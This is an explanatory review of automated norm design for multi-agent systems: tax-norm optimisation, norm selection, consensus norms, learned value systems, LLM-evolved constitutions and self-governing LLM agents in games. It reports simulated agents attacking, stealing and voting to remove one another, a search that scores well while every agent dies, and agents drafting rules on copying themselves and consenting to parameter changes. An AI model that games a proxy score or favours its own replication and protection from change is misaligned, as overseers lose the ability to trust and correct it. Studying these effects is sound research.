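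The second value is fairness, which Montes and Sierra take to mean that evaders should end up poor. Its score is twice the proportion of evaders in the poorest fifth, minus 1. They also tried two ways of combining the values. One was to multiply the two scores, counting the result as negative if both are negative. The other was to choose the norms for which the lower of the two alignment scores is as high as possible.

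The optimiser was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far. It judged each candidate by 500 simulated runs of ten steps and arrived at these norms:

| Aim | Tax rates, poorest to richest fifth (%) | Shares of the fund, poorest to richest fifth (%) | Chance of being caught | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% |
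| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% |
| Product of the two | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% |
| Highest lower score | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% |

The next table gives each set of norms' alignment scores for both values, and the Gini index and proportion of evaders in the poorest fifth that these scores imply.

| Aim | Equality score | Gini index | Fairness score | Evaders in the poorest fifth |
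|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 0.34 | 0.33 | −0.59 | 21% |
| Equality | 0.95 | 0.03 | −0.28 | 36% |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 97% |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 94% |
| Highest lower score | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 87% |

The norms for equality conflict with fairness because they let most evaders become the richest people in the society, whereas the norms for fairness also reduce inequality. The last two rows show reasonable compromises, but the optimiser cannot choose between them. That choice depends on whether a little more equality is worth letting more evaders escape poverty.

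The norms for fairness also show how a proxy can go wrong. They return only 2% of the fund to the poorest fifth, which traps evaders there. But that fifth contains 40 people and the society has only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest people are trapped with them. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents. The fairness score counts only where the evaders end up, so it doesn't favor fining them over keeping everyone around them poor.

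The "optimal" numbers are also less definitive than that term implies. The search could stop as soon as it found a score above 0.9, so other tax rates might serve equality or fairness equally well. The agents also make no decisions, so none of them start evading taxes when rates rise. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason.

### Which norm does the work?

To measure the contribution of a single norm, Montes and Sierra borrow the *Shapley value* from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. For norm *i* in a set *N*, it is

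φᵢ = Σ [*k*! (|*N*| − *k* − 1)! / |*N*|!] × [Algn(*N*′ ∪ {*i*}, *v*) − Algn(*N*′, *v*)]

where the sum covers every subset *N*′ of the other norms and *k* is the number of norms in *N*′. This is the average gain from adding norm *i*, over all the orders in which a designer could add the norms. A norm that has not yet been added takes baseline numbers: no tax, an equal share of the fund for each fifth, no detection and no fine.

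| Norm | Aim: equality | Aim: fairness | Aim: product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Chance of being caught | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The values in the equality column add up to 0.61, which is the rise in the equality score from 0.34 without taxes to 0.95 with them. The column does not justify Montes and Sierra's inference that wealth becomes more equal as soon as the taxes are collected. In the three-person example, a 30% tax leaves 7, 14 and 42 coins before anyone gets a refund, and the Gini index is still 0.37. The index falls only when the fund pays everyone an equal amount. The norm on shares gets almost no credit because its baseline is already an equal split, so its low value shows only that the optimised shares improve little on equal ones.

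A norm with a Shapley value of zero can still have an effect, because it may help in some combinations of norms and do harm in others. Montes and Sierra prove that a zero means "no effect" if adding a norm never lowers the score, but the norms they found for the product do not meet this condition. If a designer deleted the tax rates because of the 0.00 in the last column, the fund's only income would be the payments of evaders who get caught.

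### Choosing from a list of proposals

Often the candidate norms already exist, for instance as proposals from citizens, and an authority has to decide which to adopt. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, turn this into an optimisation problem. The designer supplies the candidates, their costs, the values that each one promotes, a ranking of those values, and three kinds of relation between norms:

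- Two norms are *exclusive* if they are incompatible.
- Two norms are *substitutable* if either can do the other's job.
- One norm *generalises* another if it covers everything the other covers.

A set must not contain two norms related in any of these ways, or all the special cases of a general norm. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues call a set without conflict or redundancy "sound". Such a set does not necessarily achieve any system objective, so "consistent" is a better word here.

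For each candidate *i*, the program sets *x*ᵢ to 1 (adopt) or 0 (reject). Among the consistent sets whose total cost *C* is within the budget *b*, it maximises

*w*ᵣ × *R*/*R*ₘₐₓ + *w*꜀ × (1 − *C*/*b*) + *w*ᵥ × *V*/*V*ₘₐₓ

Here *R* measures how many of the proposals the chosen norms represent, *V* measures how well they support the society's values, and the three weights add up to 1. The middle term is zero if the program adopts nothing. To compute *V*, the program gives the lowest-ranked value a utility of 1, and every other value 1 plus the utilities of all the values below it. Three ranked values get utilities of 4, 2 and 1, so the top value outweighs the other two together. *V* is the sum of the utilities of the values that each adopted norm promotes.

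Three norms from their example of an airport border are enough to show the effect of the ranking:

- *A*: all passengers may cross the border freely (promotes free movement, costs 0).
- *B*: all passengers must register their passports (promotes safety, costs 2).
- *C*: visitors must fill in a form (promotes safety, costs 2).

*A* and *B* are exclusive, which leaves five consistent sets. Suppose that only the values count, so *w*ᵥ = 1.

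| Norms adopted | Cost | *V* if free movement ranks first | *V* if safety ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *B* | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| *C* | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| *A* and *C* | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| *B* and *C* | 4 | 2 | 4 |

With a budget of 5, the program adopts *A* and *C* if the society ranks free movement first, and *B* and *C* if it ranks safety first. If the budget falls to 3, *B* and *C* together exceed it, so the program adopts *A* and *C* whichever value the society ranks first.

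It is odd to let everyone cross freely (*A*) and also make visitors fill in a form (*C*). The program allows this because the designer listed a conflict between *A* and *B* only. If the designer adds a conflict between *A* and *C*, and free movement ranks first, then *A* alone scores 2, the same as *B* and *C* together. Two norms that promote the lesser value count as much as one that promotes the greater, and three would count for more, so the number of proposed norms can override the ranking of values.

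*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) allows a norm to demote values as well as promote them, on a scale from −1 to 1. If *A* fully demotes safety, *C* fully demotes free movement, and free movement ranks above safety, then *A* scores 2 − 1 = 1 and *C* scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the best choice is *A* alone. The paper reports a combination like *A* and *C* as the answer to its own version of this example, but its formula favours *A*. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020) addresses the same problem.

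Choosing the best consistent set of norms is NP-hard even without values, but commercial solvers perform well. In the 2018 tests on randomly generated problems, the median time for 5,000 norms was 199 seconds without values and 227 seconds with randomly assigned values. Serramia and colleagues suggest using the method on Parlement et Citoyens, a French website for public consultations on new laws, which had gathered 1,411 proposals by November 2017. A solver could easily handle that many, but somebody would first have to decide which values each proposal promotes and which proposals conflict.

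### Norms that need a consensus

DESMON doesn't need a formula for each value, because it relies on users' complaints. In *Automated synthesis of norms in social networks*, Mendizabal Borda (2015) adapted it from SIMON for online communities, working with Fanscup, a company that runs websites for football fans. Fanscup had appointed its most active users as moderators, but some stopped moderating and others enforced their own opinions instead of the site's rules.

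IRON and SIMON put a norm into force after a single conflict, whereas DESMON holds each new norm back while it keeps a running average of the norm's necessity, measured here as the proportion of violations that lead to complaints. DESMON puts the norm into force once it has more than 50 observations and the average exceeds α + 0.05, where α is a threshold. It drops the norm if the average falls below α − 0.05.

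Mendizabal Borda simulated a community of 100 users. In different runs, 30, 50 or 70 of them complained about all the spam they saw, and the rest posted spam. The result depended on whether the proportion of complainers was above or below α:

| Proportion of complainers | IRON | SIMON | DESMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above α | One norm for each spammer | One norm against all spam | One norm against all spam |
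| Equal to α | Never settles | Never settles | Never settles |
| Below α | Never settles | Never settles | No norms |

When too few users object, IRON and SIMON keep reviving the norm after each new complaint, whereas DESMON leaves the community unregulated.

The designer sets the threshold α, which determines how much agreement a norm needs. At α = 0.1, complaints from 30 users were enough to ban spam for everyone, although the other 70 users posted it, but at α = 0.5 the same community got no norm. Depending on α, "consensus" can mean anything from a small minority to nearly everyone. DESMON also counts all complaints equally, so it cannot distinguish mild dislike among many users from serious harm to a few.

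### Learning what people value

The two optimisers depend even more on the designer. Montes and Sierra deliberately give the designer complete control over what a value means in a particular system, and they describe their functions as proxies. They suggest that a program could instead score outcomes separately for each agent, since people may understand the same value differently. In the selection method, the designer decides which values a norm promotes. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* notes that researchers often use such functions but seldom show mathematically how to derive them.

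A society may also have no single ranking of values. Serramia and colleagues accept incomplete rankings, but their program breaks ties at random. If a society cannot decide whether privacy matters more than transparency, its norms may favor one over the other by chance.

One reply is to learn the values from the people concerned. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, ask people to compare pairs of options, both by how well each option serves a particular value and by which they prefer overall. A program then learns three things:

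- a *grounding*, shared by the whole society, which gives each option *e* a score *A*ᵢ(*e*) for each value *i*
- several value systems, each a list of weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1
- an assignment of each person to one of these value systems

The overall score of an option under a value system is *A*(*e*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*A*ᵢ(*e*), and the predicted probability that a person prefers *e* to *e*′ is

exp *A*(*e*) / (exp *A*(*e*) + exp *A*(*e*′))

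so the model expects people to prefer the option with the higher score. Suppose that half the passengers on a railway are travelling on business and give speed a weight of 0.8 and cheapness 0.2. The other half are going shopping and have the opposite weights.

| Train | Speed | Cheapness | Business travellers' score | Shoppers' score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
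| Local | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

A single value system with equal weights would predict that everyone prefers the express, which is wrong for all the shoppers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure *representativeness*, the proportion of a person's comparisons that the assigned value system predicts correctly, averaged over everyone. In this example, representativeness is 0.5 with one value system and 1 with two. Giving each person a separate value system would also achieve 1, so they also measure *conciseness*, which is low if any two value systems make nearly the same predictions. In a case study with real data on choices between train routes, they examine whether the learned value systems reflect the purposes people gave for their trips, such as business or shopping.

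This method learns values and leaves the choice of norms to another program. A designer could use the learned weights instead of an assumed ranking, but would still have to decide what to do when the groups disagree. The designer could treat each group's score as a separate objective and look for norms that maximize the lowest score, as Montes and Sierra did with equality and fairness. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) takes a related approach, adjusting the parameters of norms to serve several values and groups of agents at once, whether or not the values are compatible.

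Learning also relies on people agreeing about what each value means, even if they weigh it differently. That is plausible for the speed of a train but less so for fairness in the tax model, which one person might take to mean punishing evaders and another protecting the honest poor. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how well a shared grounding fits people's comparisons, so a poor fit would reveal such a disagreement. The designer would then have to find a separate meaning of fairness for each group or choose one for everybody.

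## Can language models write good norms for groups of agents?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write norms in plain English or as short computer programs. If the agents are also language models, a designer can put the norms in their instructions without translating them into logic. A set of natural-language norms for such a group is called a *constitution*.

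A program searches for a good constitution by giving every agent the same rules, simulating the group and scoring the result. A language model then reads the rules and the score and proposes an edit. The program keeps the edits that score well and repeats the process. *MAC* (2026) describes a variant without a simulated society, in which language models edit one rule at a time and a program evaluates each edit on validation data.

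Unlike inductive learning, a language model doesn't require the designer to list in advance which conditions a rule may contain. But nobody can prove that the resulting norms are sound, because the effect of a rule like "share your surplus" depends on how a model interprets it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that earlier researchers knew how their agents adopted norms because they had built the agents. With language models, researchers may not know the mechanism.

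### Six agents on a grid

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) simulated six agents on a 6 × 6 grid for 40 turns. Three of them form a team that needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter. The other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. An agent sees only its own square and the eight around it. On each turn it takes one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking.

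Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two agents are left at the end. An agent can protect itself by depositing more or by harming a rival.

The score of a run is

*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*)

where *P* is productivity (the average progress of the two projects), *V* is the share of agents still alive, and *C* is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1. Since *V* cannot exceed 1/3, the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

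The search starts from three rules that tell agents to sabotage, hoard and look after themselves. Three populations of ten constitutions evolve side by side for 30 iterations, and every five iterations the best fifth of each population migrates to a neighbouring one. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, edits the rules and plays all six agents. Each new constitution gets two simulated runs.

| Constitution | Productivity | Agents alive at the end | Conflict | Score |
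|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three competitive rules | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Three general principles | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Rules a model wrote in one attempt | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved rules | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The general principles are to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the rules in the third row. The evolved constitution has seven rules in order of priority, and the first begins, "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately." The other six are to deposit more than their lowest-contributing teammate, gather when they have nothing to deposit, head for whatever the team lacks most, share any surplus, broadcast only when they find a rich cluster, and fight only if attacked.

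### Where the gain comes from

Two of the six agents survive under each of the last three constitutions, and neither the general principles nor the evolved rules lead to any conflict. The whole rise from 0.249 to 0.556 therefore comes from productivity. The search found a better way to organise a building crew, with hardly any trade-off between social goals.

Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the gain to agents talking less. Social actions, mostly messages, made up 62.2% of agents' actions under the general principles and 0.9% under the evolved rules. Each message uses up a turn in this game. In one run, an agent already carrying wood used its turn to announce where it had found the wood. But the best constitution had already reached 0.517 by iteration 18, when a quarter of agents' actions were still social. The rule about depositing first appeared at iteration 23 and raised the best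 score to 0.577, so most of the improvement came before that rule.

The baselines are also weak. The evolved rules score 123% higher than the "human-designed" constitution, but that constitution is just three general principles, none of which covers the Overseer or when to deposit. Anyone who knew the game could have written "deposit what you carry straight away". The comparison shows that specific instructions work better than general ones in this game, but not that search outperforms a competent designer.

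Claude's single attempt also relied on an incomplete and partly inaccurate prompt. Kumar and colleagues write that the prompt explained the objective, but the published prompt omits the formula for the score and describes the game as having no explicit winner. It also gives a carrying limit of one resource at a time per agent, whereas the simulation has no limit. By contrast, the model that edited the evolved rules received the score, productivity and conflict rate of the constitution it was revising.

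The search and the final test use the same environment, and two of the ten final runs come from the search. Kumar and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether the rules would help on another map or with other projects. Results also vary from one search to another. Three searches with a single population reached 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, while two searches with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530.

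One detail of the published game cannot be right. With an elimination every ten turns, the agents have 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns between them. The paper states that they gather one unit per turn, which would limit them to 180 units, but 91% productivity implies roughly 270.

### Imposed rules and voted rules

The agents could also write the rules themselves. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared the two approaches in three games, again using only GPT-OSS-120B. Some groups received an evolved constitution. Others began with no rules, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which passed by majority vote without debate. A third set of groups had no constitution. The comparison used 90 runs, and another 90 tested the effect of changing the incentives.

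The first game is a longer version of the grid, with 80 turns. In the public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool. In the trading game, each agent has a private stock of goods and a private list of what it needs. The score has the same form in all three games, but productivity and conflict are defined differently in each.

| Game | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
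|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

Evolved rules clearly perform best in the first two games. On this grid an agent can send a message and still act in the same turn, so the gain does not depend on messages taking up turns. In trading, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a good trade depends on what the other side has and wants, so a general rule adds little to the model's own judgement. The evolved trading rules are correspondingly mild, such as one that encourages agents to accept fair trades.

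In the grid experiment, one agent is eliminated every ten turns, so all six are gone by turn 60 whatever the constitution. According to the appendix, no agent survived any of the runs. The survival term in the "Stability Score" therefore made no difference to the comparison, and the evolved constitution scored 0.458 out of a possible 0.5 even though every agent died.

### When contributing destroys value

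In the public goods game, each player receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to put into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by *m* and divides it equally among the surviving players. With six players and *m* = 1.5, each contributed token returns 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.25 to the contributor. Each player gets 15 tokens if everyone contributes everything, but if one player keeps all ten, that player gets 22.5 and the others get 12.5. A player may also spend one token to take three from another player. Every ten rounds, the Overseer eliminates the poorest player.

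The evolved constitution has three rules. Players must contribute all ten tokens, spend one token to punish anyone who contributed less in the previous round (one token per round at most), and announce that they will contribute fully.

Niranjani and colleagues then kept these rules and lowered the multiplier. At *m* = 0.75, ten tokens in the pool become 7.5, so players who obey the rules make the group poorer. The evolved rules, which had scored best of the three, now scored worst.

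The scores need some unpacking, because productivity is average wealth divided by what each player would have if everyone contributed everything and nobody were eliminated. That benchmark is 10*m* tokens per round, so it shrinks along with the multiplier. If all players contribute everything, each surviving player earns exactly 10*m* per round and *m* cancels out. Four players leave after rounds 10, 20, 30 and 40, and two remain, so

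*P* = (10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 40 + 40) / (6 × 40) = 0.75

*S* = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.475

Full contribution therefore scores 0.475 whether it makes the players rich or poor. If nobody contributes or punishes, the score is 0.35 at *m* = 1.5 and 0.6 at *m* = 0.75, although the players have the same number of tokens in both cases.

Multiplying the published productivity figures by the benchmark gives the average number of tokens per player over the whole game, shown here in brackets after the score:

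| Multiplier | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 (284) | 0.380 (338) | 0.470 (444) |
| 1.0 | 0.422 (261) | 0.465 (292) | 0.475 (300) |
| 0.75 | 0.513 (251) | 0.536 (263) | 0.477 (226) |

Groups without a constitution scored much higher at the lowest multiplier even though they were poorer. Groups with evolved rules scored the same even though their wealth had halved. The main conclusion still holds because players end up with the fewest tokens under the evolved rules when contributing destroys value.

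However, the loss is smaller than the earlier gain. Each player earns 37 fewer tokens under the evolved rules than under voted rules at *m* = 0.75, but 106 more at *m* = 1.5. A designer who considered the two multipliers equally likely would still do better on average with the evolved rules.

A condition such as "contribute everything if the multiplier is above 1" would avoid the loss. Adding one would have made no difference during the search, because every simulation used a multiplier of 1.5.

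### Why no group voted for punishment

None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules proposed that agents should pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues take this as a sign that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members.

The evidence for that reading is weak. Only the public goods game has an action for punishing, so 20 of the 30 groups had no such action to write a rule about. And 29 of the 30 groups did adopt penalties, such as a smaller share of resources for agents who contribute too little. They were willing to sanction members but assumed that somebody else would carry out the sanctions. Nothing in the simulation did, and the agents read about automatic deductions that never took place.

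The two methods also used different information. The prompt for the model that evolved the public goods rules included the scoring formula, a description of the punishment action and a statement that full contribution was best for the group. The published prompt for proposing amendments contains none of this, although the agents' instructions for playing the game do describe punishment.

The appendix's figures imply that the agents almost certainly punished one another, even though it reports that no group spent any tokens on punishment. At *m* = 1, contributions neither create nor destroy wealth, so a group that never punishes must have a productivity of exactly 0.75. Groups with evolved rules matched this almost exactly, while groups without a constitution averaged 0.65. Each punishment token destroys four tokens of wealth, one from the punisher and three from the target. The wealth missing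 from groups without a constitution therefore corresponds to nearly 60 punishment tokens per run, and the published scores include a deduction of the right size for that. The same calculation gives about 11 tokens per run for groups with voted rules. Agents may have punished so much because making another player poorer is also a way to avoid elimination.

It is unclear whether the threat of punishment made the evolved rules work. A player who keeps all ten tokens while the others contribute gains 7.5. If all five of the others punish, that player loses 15, but if only two do, it loses 6 and still gains overall. Language models may also respond to punishment differently from people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares experiments in which the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of simulated agents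 by 0.25 to 2.32. The instruction to contribute ten tokens may have been enough on its own, and Niranjani and colleagues did not test the constitution without its punishment rule.

Deliberation may still help by raising subjects that a designer left out of the score. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents that drafted a constitution for AI agents came up with rules on copying and modifying themselves, and on something like consent to changes in their parameters.

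### Laws that run as programs

A penalty that agents vote for has no effect unless something enforces it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) solves this by having agents write their laws as Python functions, which the simulation executes. The study builds on GovSim, a test of whether language models can share a resource without exhausting it. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario in the original GovSim ended in collapse.

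Five agents share a lake for 12 rounds. After each round the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. The agents discuss and propose laws, which can cap catches, impose penalties, move resources or remove an agent from the group. A sandbox runs each proposal on a copy of the current state and reports what would change. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round.

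Rehm tried eight models, with five runs each, on three lakes. A run succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved.

| Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round (the group needs 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government raised the number of successful runs from 21 to 30 out of 40 when fish were plentiful. This is weak evidence, because the *p*-value is 0.035 on its own but 0.211 after correcting for the study's six comparisons.

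The poorest lake can feed only four agents, so the group must use savings or lose a member. Across all three lakes, 16.9% of proposed laws had a preview that named agents the law would remove, but the agents passed only 1.6% of these.

Rehm then took a law from one of the runs and changed when it would take effect. When the law removed an agent at once, so that the ballot named the victim, 8.3% of votes were in favour, compared with 54.7% when the removal would happen only after the stock fell to ten units. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version and its usual summary mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not misunderstood the law. Showing voters the full code instead of a summary lowered approval to 4.2% for the immediate version and 35.4% for the delayed one.

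A related weakness of the sandbox is that it tests a law only in the lake's current state. One group passed a welfare law that paid poor agents without taking the money from the treasury. No agent was poor enough to qualify during the test, so the sandbox found no fault, but the simulation cancelled every payment the law later triggered. Another group voted 5–0 for a law whose preview showed all five agents staying in the game. Two rounds later the law removed four of them, but the run counts as a success because nobody starved.

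A planner that checks social laws searches for a future state in which things go wrong, rather than testing only the present state. These laws are already programs, so a similar search could test them against possible future states of the lake before the vote.

On the poorest lake, either starting the group with 100 units in a shared treasury or letting the models reason at length before acting raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members, while all eleven that succeeded with extended reasoning did so by removing some members. A search that used only the success rate as its score would rate the two changes equally.

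### Rules that somebody can check

A designer who cannot build enforcement into the environment needs rules that people can check against records. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* gives the example of an attendance policy for a restaurant. A language model may write a fluent policy that relies on a tracking system or staff testimony, even though the only available record is a check-in log.

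The paper's method, GNRS-Search, assembles a rule from five parts before writing any prose: whom it covers (scope), when it applies (trigger), what it requires (norm), what would prove a violation (evidence) and what happens next (procedure). Options for each part come from templates, from descriptions of the workplace and its records, and from a language model. Starting from one combination, the program makes 200 attempts to change it. It accepts a change from score *s* to score *s*′ with probability

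min(1, exp((*s*′ − *s*) / 0.08))

The search always accepts an improvement. It also accepts a drop of 0.04 about 61% of the time and a drop of 0.16 about 14% of the time, which helps it escape combinations that no single change would improve. A language model then polishes the result, and a check rejects any rewording that loses the required evidence.

Another language model rated the rules for 88 test goals on specificity, executability, fluency, readability and faithfulness to the goal. The average score rose from 68.8% for direct prompting to 81.0%. The paper attributes most of this gain to executability, but specificity and faithfulness each rose by about 20 points and executability by only 12.

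A separate automatic check tests whether the chosen parts fit the available records. Direct prompting never passed it, and GNRS-Search passed 51.1% of the time. Without options from a language model, the pass rate rose to 77.3% but the average rating fell to 67.2%. The check matched human judgements on only about 64% of tasks. In an audit of 48 tasks, people judged 75.0% of the full method's rules to be executable and 81.3% of those from the version without the language model's options, but they preferred the full method overall.

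The method also did well on 53 tasks based on real policies, where every rule passed the automatic check. Passing was easier because each task came with a card that already listed the context, triggers, required conduct and evidence. If the description of the workplace is wrong, quality drops by 9.7 points.

No agent had to follow any of these rules, so the results measure how well a rule reads and whether someone could check it, but not whether it changes behaviour. Simulation tests that, so the two methods would complement each other. Evaluating the written rules in this way should have caught the voted penalties in the public goods game, because they relied on an enforcement procedure that did not exist.

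### How much depends on the model

The experiments with evolved constitutions used a single model for the agents. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gives a reason to expect different results with other models. Four buyers and four sellers traded under five sets of market rules, with the same values and costs each time. The table shows the percentage of the possible gains from trade that each model achieved under three of those sets.

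| Market rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, matched centrally | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Open offers, which agents accept or add to in turn | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

A search for the most efficient market would choose sealed bids for three of these models and open offers for Claude Sonnet. If it tested only Claude Sonnet, it would recommend rules under which Gemini loses almost two-thirds of the possible gains. The effect of self-government also varies by model. On Rehm's richest lake, letting agents make laws raised the success rate of Qwen 3.5 122B from 60% to 100% but lowered that of Mistral Small 4 from 60% to 20%. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), in which groups of agents propose their own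 norms, also finds that models behave similarly within a family but differently across families.

More reasoning does not reliably make agents better at governing themselves. It helped on the poorest lake, where agents proposed and passed more laws. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models tend to free-ride in a public goods game, even though each agent can join an institution whose members reward and punish one another.

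A stronger model could also do the editing. In the constitution experiments, GPT-OSS-120B made small changes to a list of rules. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a coding agent redesigns the whole process by which another language model writes strategies for agents in social dilemmas, and its designs beat hand-designed ones in several independent runs. The paper proposes giving such an agent hostile objectives to see whether it discovers exploitative designs. Even with a well-meant objective, a more capable editor would be better at raising whatever the score measures. On the 80-turn grid, that would mean finishing the buildings sooner, but the editor would have no more reason than before to make sure any agents were left to use them.

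## How can anyone tell whether a synthesised norm is sound and useful?

On the 80-turn grid, an evolved constitution scored 0.458 out of a possible 0.5 even though every agent died. One number can hide such a failure because a norm has to meet several requirements at once. Suppose a program has written a speed limit for a road past a school. Before relying on it, the road authority needs to know:

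- Do the collisions stop if drivers comply?
- Would there be collisions without the limit?
- Can buses and ambulances still do their work?
- Does the limit conflict with other norms, such as a minimum speed on the same road?
- Can the authority detect violations?
- Will the limit still work if the drivers or their incentives change?

No single method answers all of these questions. For instance, a planner's proof that a law is robust does not show whether the authority's cameras can catch speeding drivers.

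### What a proof covers

A designer can write the first three questions as similar ATL formulas and check them with a model checker. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬collision, in which ∅ is the empty group, means that no collision ever occurs, whatever the agents do.

| Question | Banned actions in the model | Formula | Answer the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does compliance prevent collisions? | Removed | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬collision | True |
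| Is the norm needed? | Left in | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬collision | False |
| Can each agent *i* still reach its goal? | Removed | ⟨⟨*i*⟩⟩F goalᵢ | True |

A ban on all movement passes the first two checks and fails the third.

Removing the banned actions assumes that every agent obeys. To find out how many agents can break the norm before it fails, the designer can leave those actions available to some agents and check again. With ten agents, covering every case of one offender takes ten runs, and covering every pair takes 45.

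Like a planner's proof, these answers hold only for the model.

### Norms that agents cannot obey together

A program that adds norms one at a time may produce two that are incompatible. Santos, Zahn and colleagues, in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, survey methods for finding such cases. They define a normative conflict as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another. (This differs from the "conflicts" that IRON looks for, which are unwanted events such as collisions.)

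A direct conflict is visible in the norms themselves, such as when one norm obliges a car to change lanes and another prohibits it. An indirect conflict depends on facts about the domain. For example, a duty to overtake conflicts with a ban on changing lanes only because overtaking involves changing lanes, so a program that isn't given this fact will miss the conflict.

One test for consistency is to write down the conditions for complying with each norm, then check whether they can all hold together. Permissions add no conditions, because an agent can always decline to use one. The test therefore misses the inconsistency between a norm that permits parking and another that prohibits it, since a driver who doesn't park violates neither.

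An agent can sometimes obey two norms even when they overlap. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) gives the example of a duty to help your sister and a ban on helping her cook. You can obey both by helping her with something else, unless cooking is the only help she needs.

The conflict detection methods that Santos and colleagues survey all compare only two norms at a time, so they can miss conflicts that arise only among three or more. Suppose a car at a T-junction can turn left, turn right or stop, and three norms each ban one of these actions. Any two of the norms leave the car one lawful action, but all three together leave none. Sileno and Zurek's definition would catch this case, because it treats any state with no acceptable action as an unresolved conflict. Checking larger groups takes more work, because 100 norms form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 groups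 of three.

Once a program has found a conflict between norms, somebody has to decide which norm to change or remove. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) proposes choosing which norms to keep, modify or remove before the agents start work, so that they don't have to use resources resolving conflicts later. The designer then has to repeat the earlier checks, because the changed or removed norm may have been the one preventing collisions.

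### When a perfect fit means little

A norm learned from labelled traces may fit them by chance. The road past the school had four kinds of state and 4,096 possible prohibitions. Suppose the school had labelled ten journeys by tossing a coin. Each prohibition would have a 1 in 2¹⁰ (1,024) chance of matching all ten labels, so on average four of the 4,096 would do so despite being worthless. With 20 journeys, the average falls to 0.004.

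More data protects against chance but not against a confounder, which is a hidden cause of both the behaviour and the outcome. Suppose a delivery company records 100 journeys. In 20 of them the driver is late, and late drivers both exceed 50 km/h and read messages from the depot while driving. Reading the messages causes collisions, but of the two behaviours the company records only speeding.

| Drivers | Journeys | Without a speed limit | With a speed limit that all obey |
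|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 80 | Slow, not reading, no collision | Slow, not reading, no collision |
| Late | 20 | Fast, reading, collision | Slow, reading, collision |

The norm "never exceed 50 km/h" correctly classifies all 100 journeys in the data from before the limit, but putting it into force prevents none of the 20 collisions.

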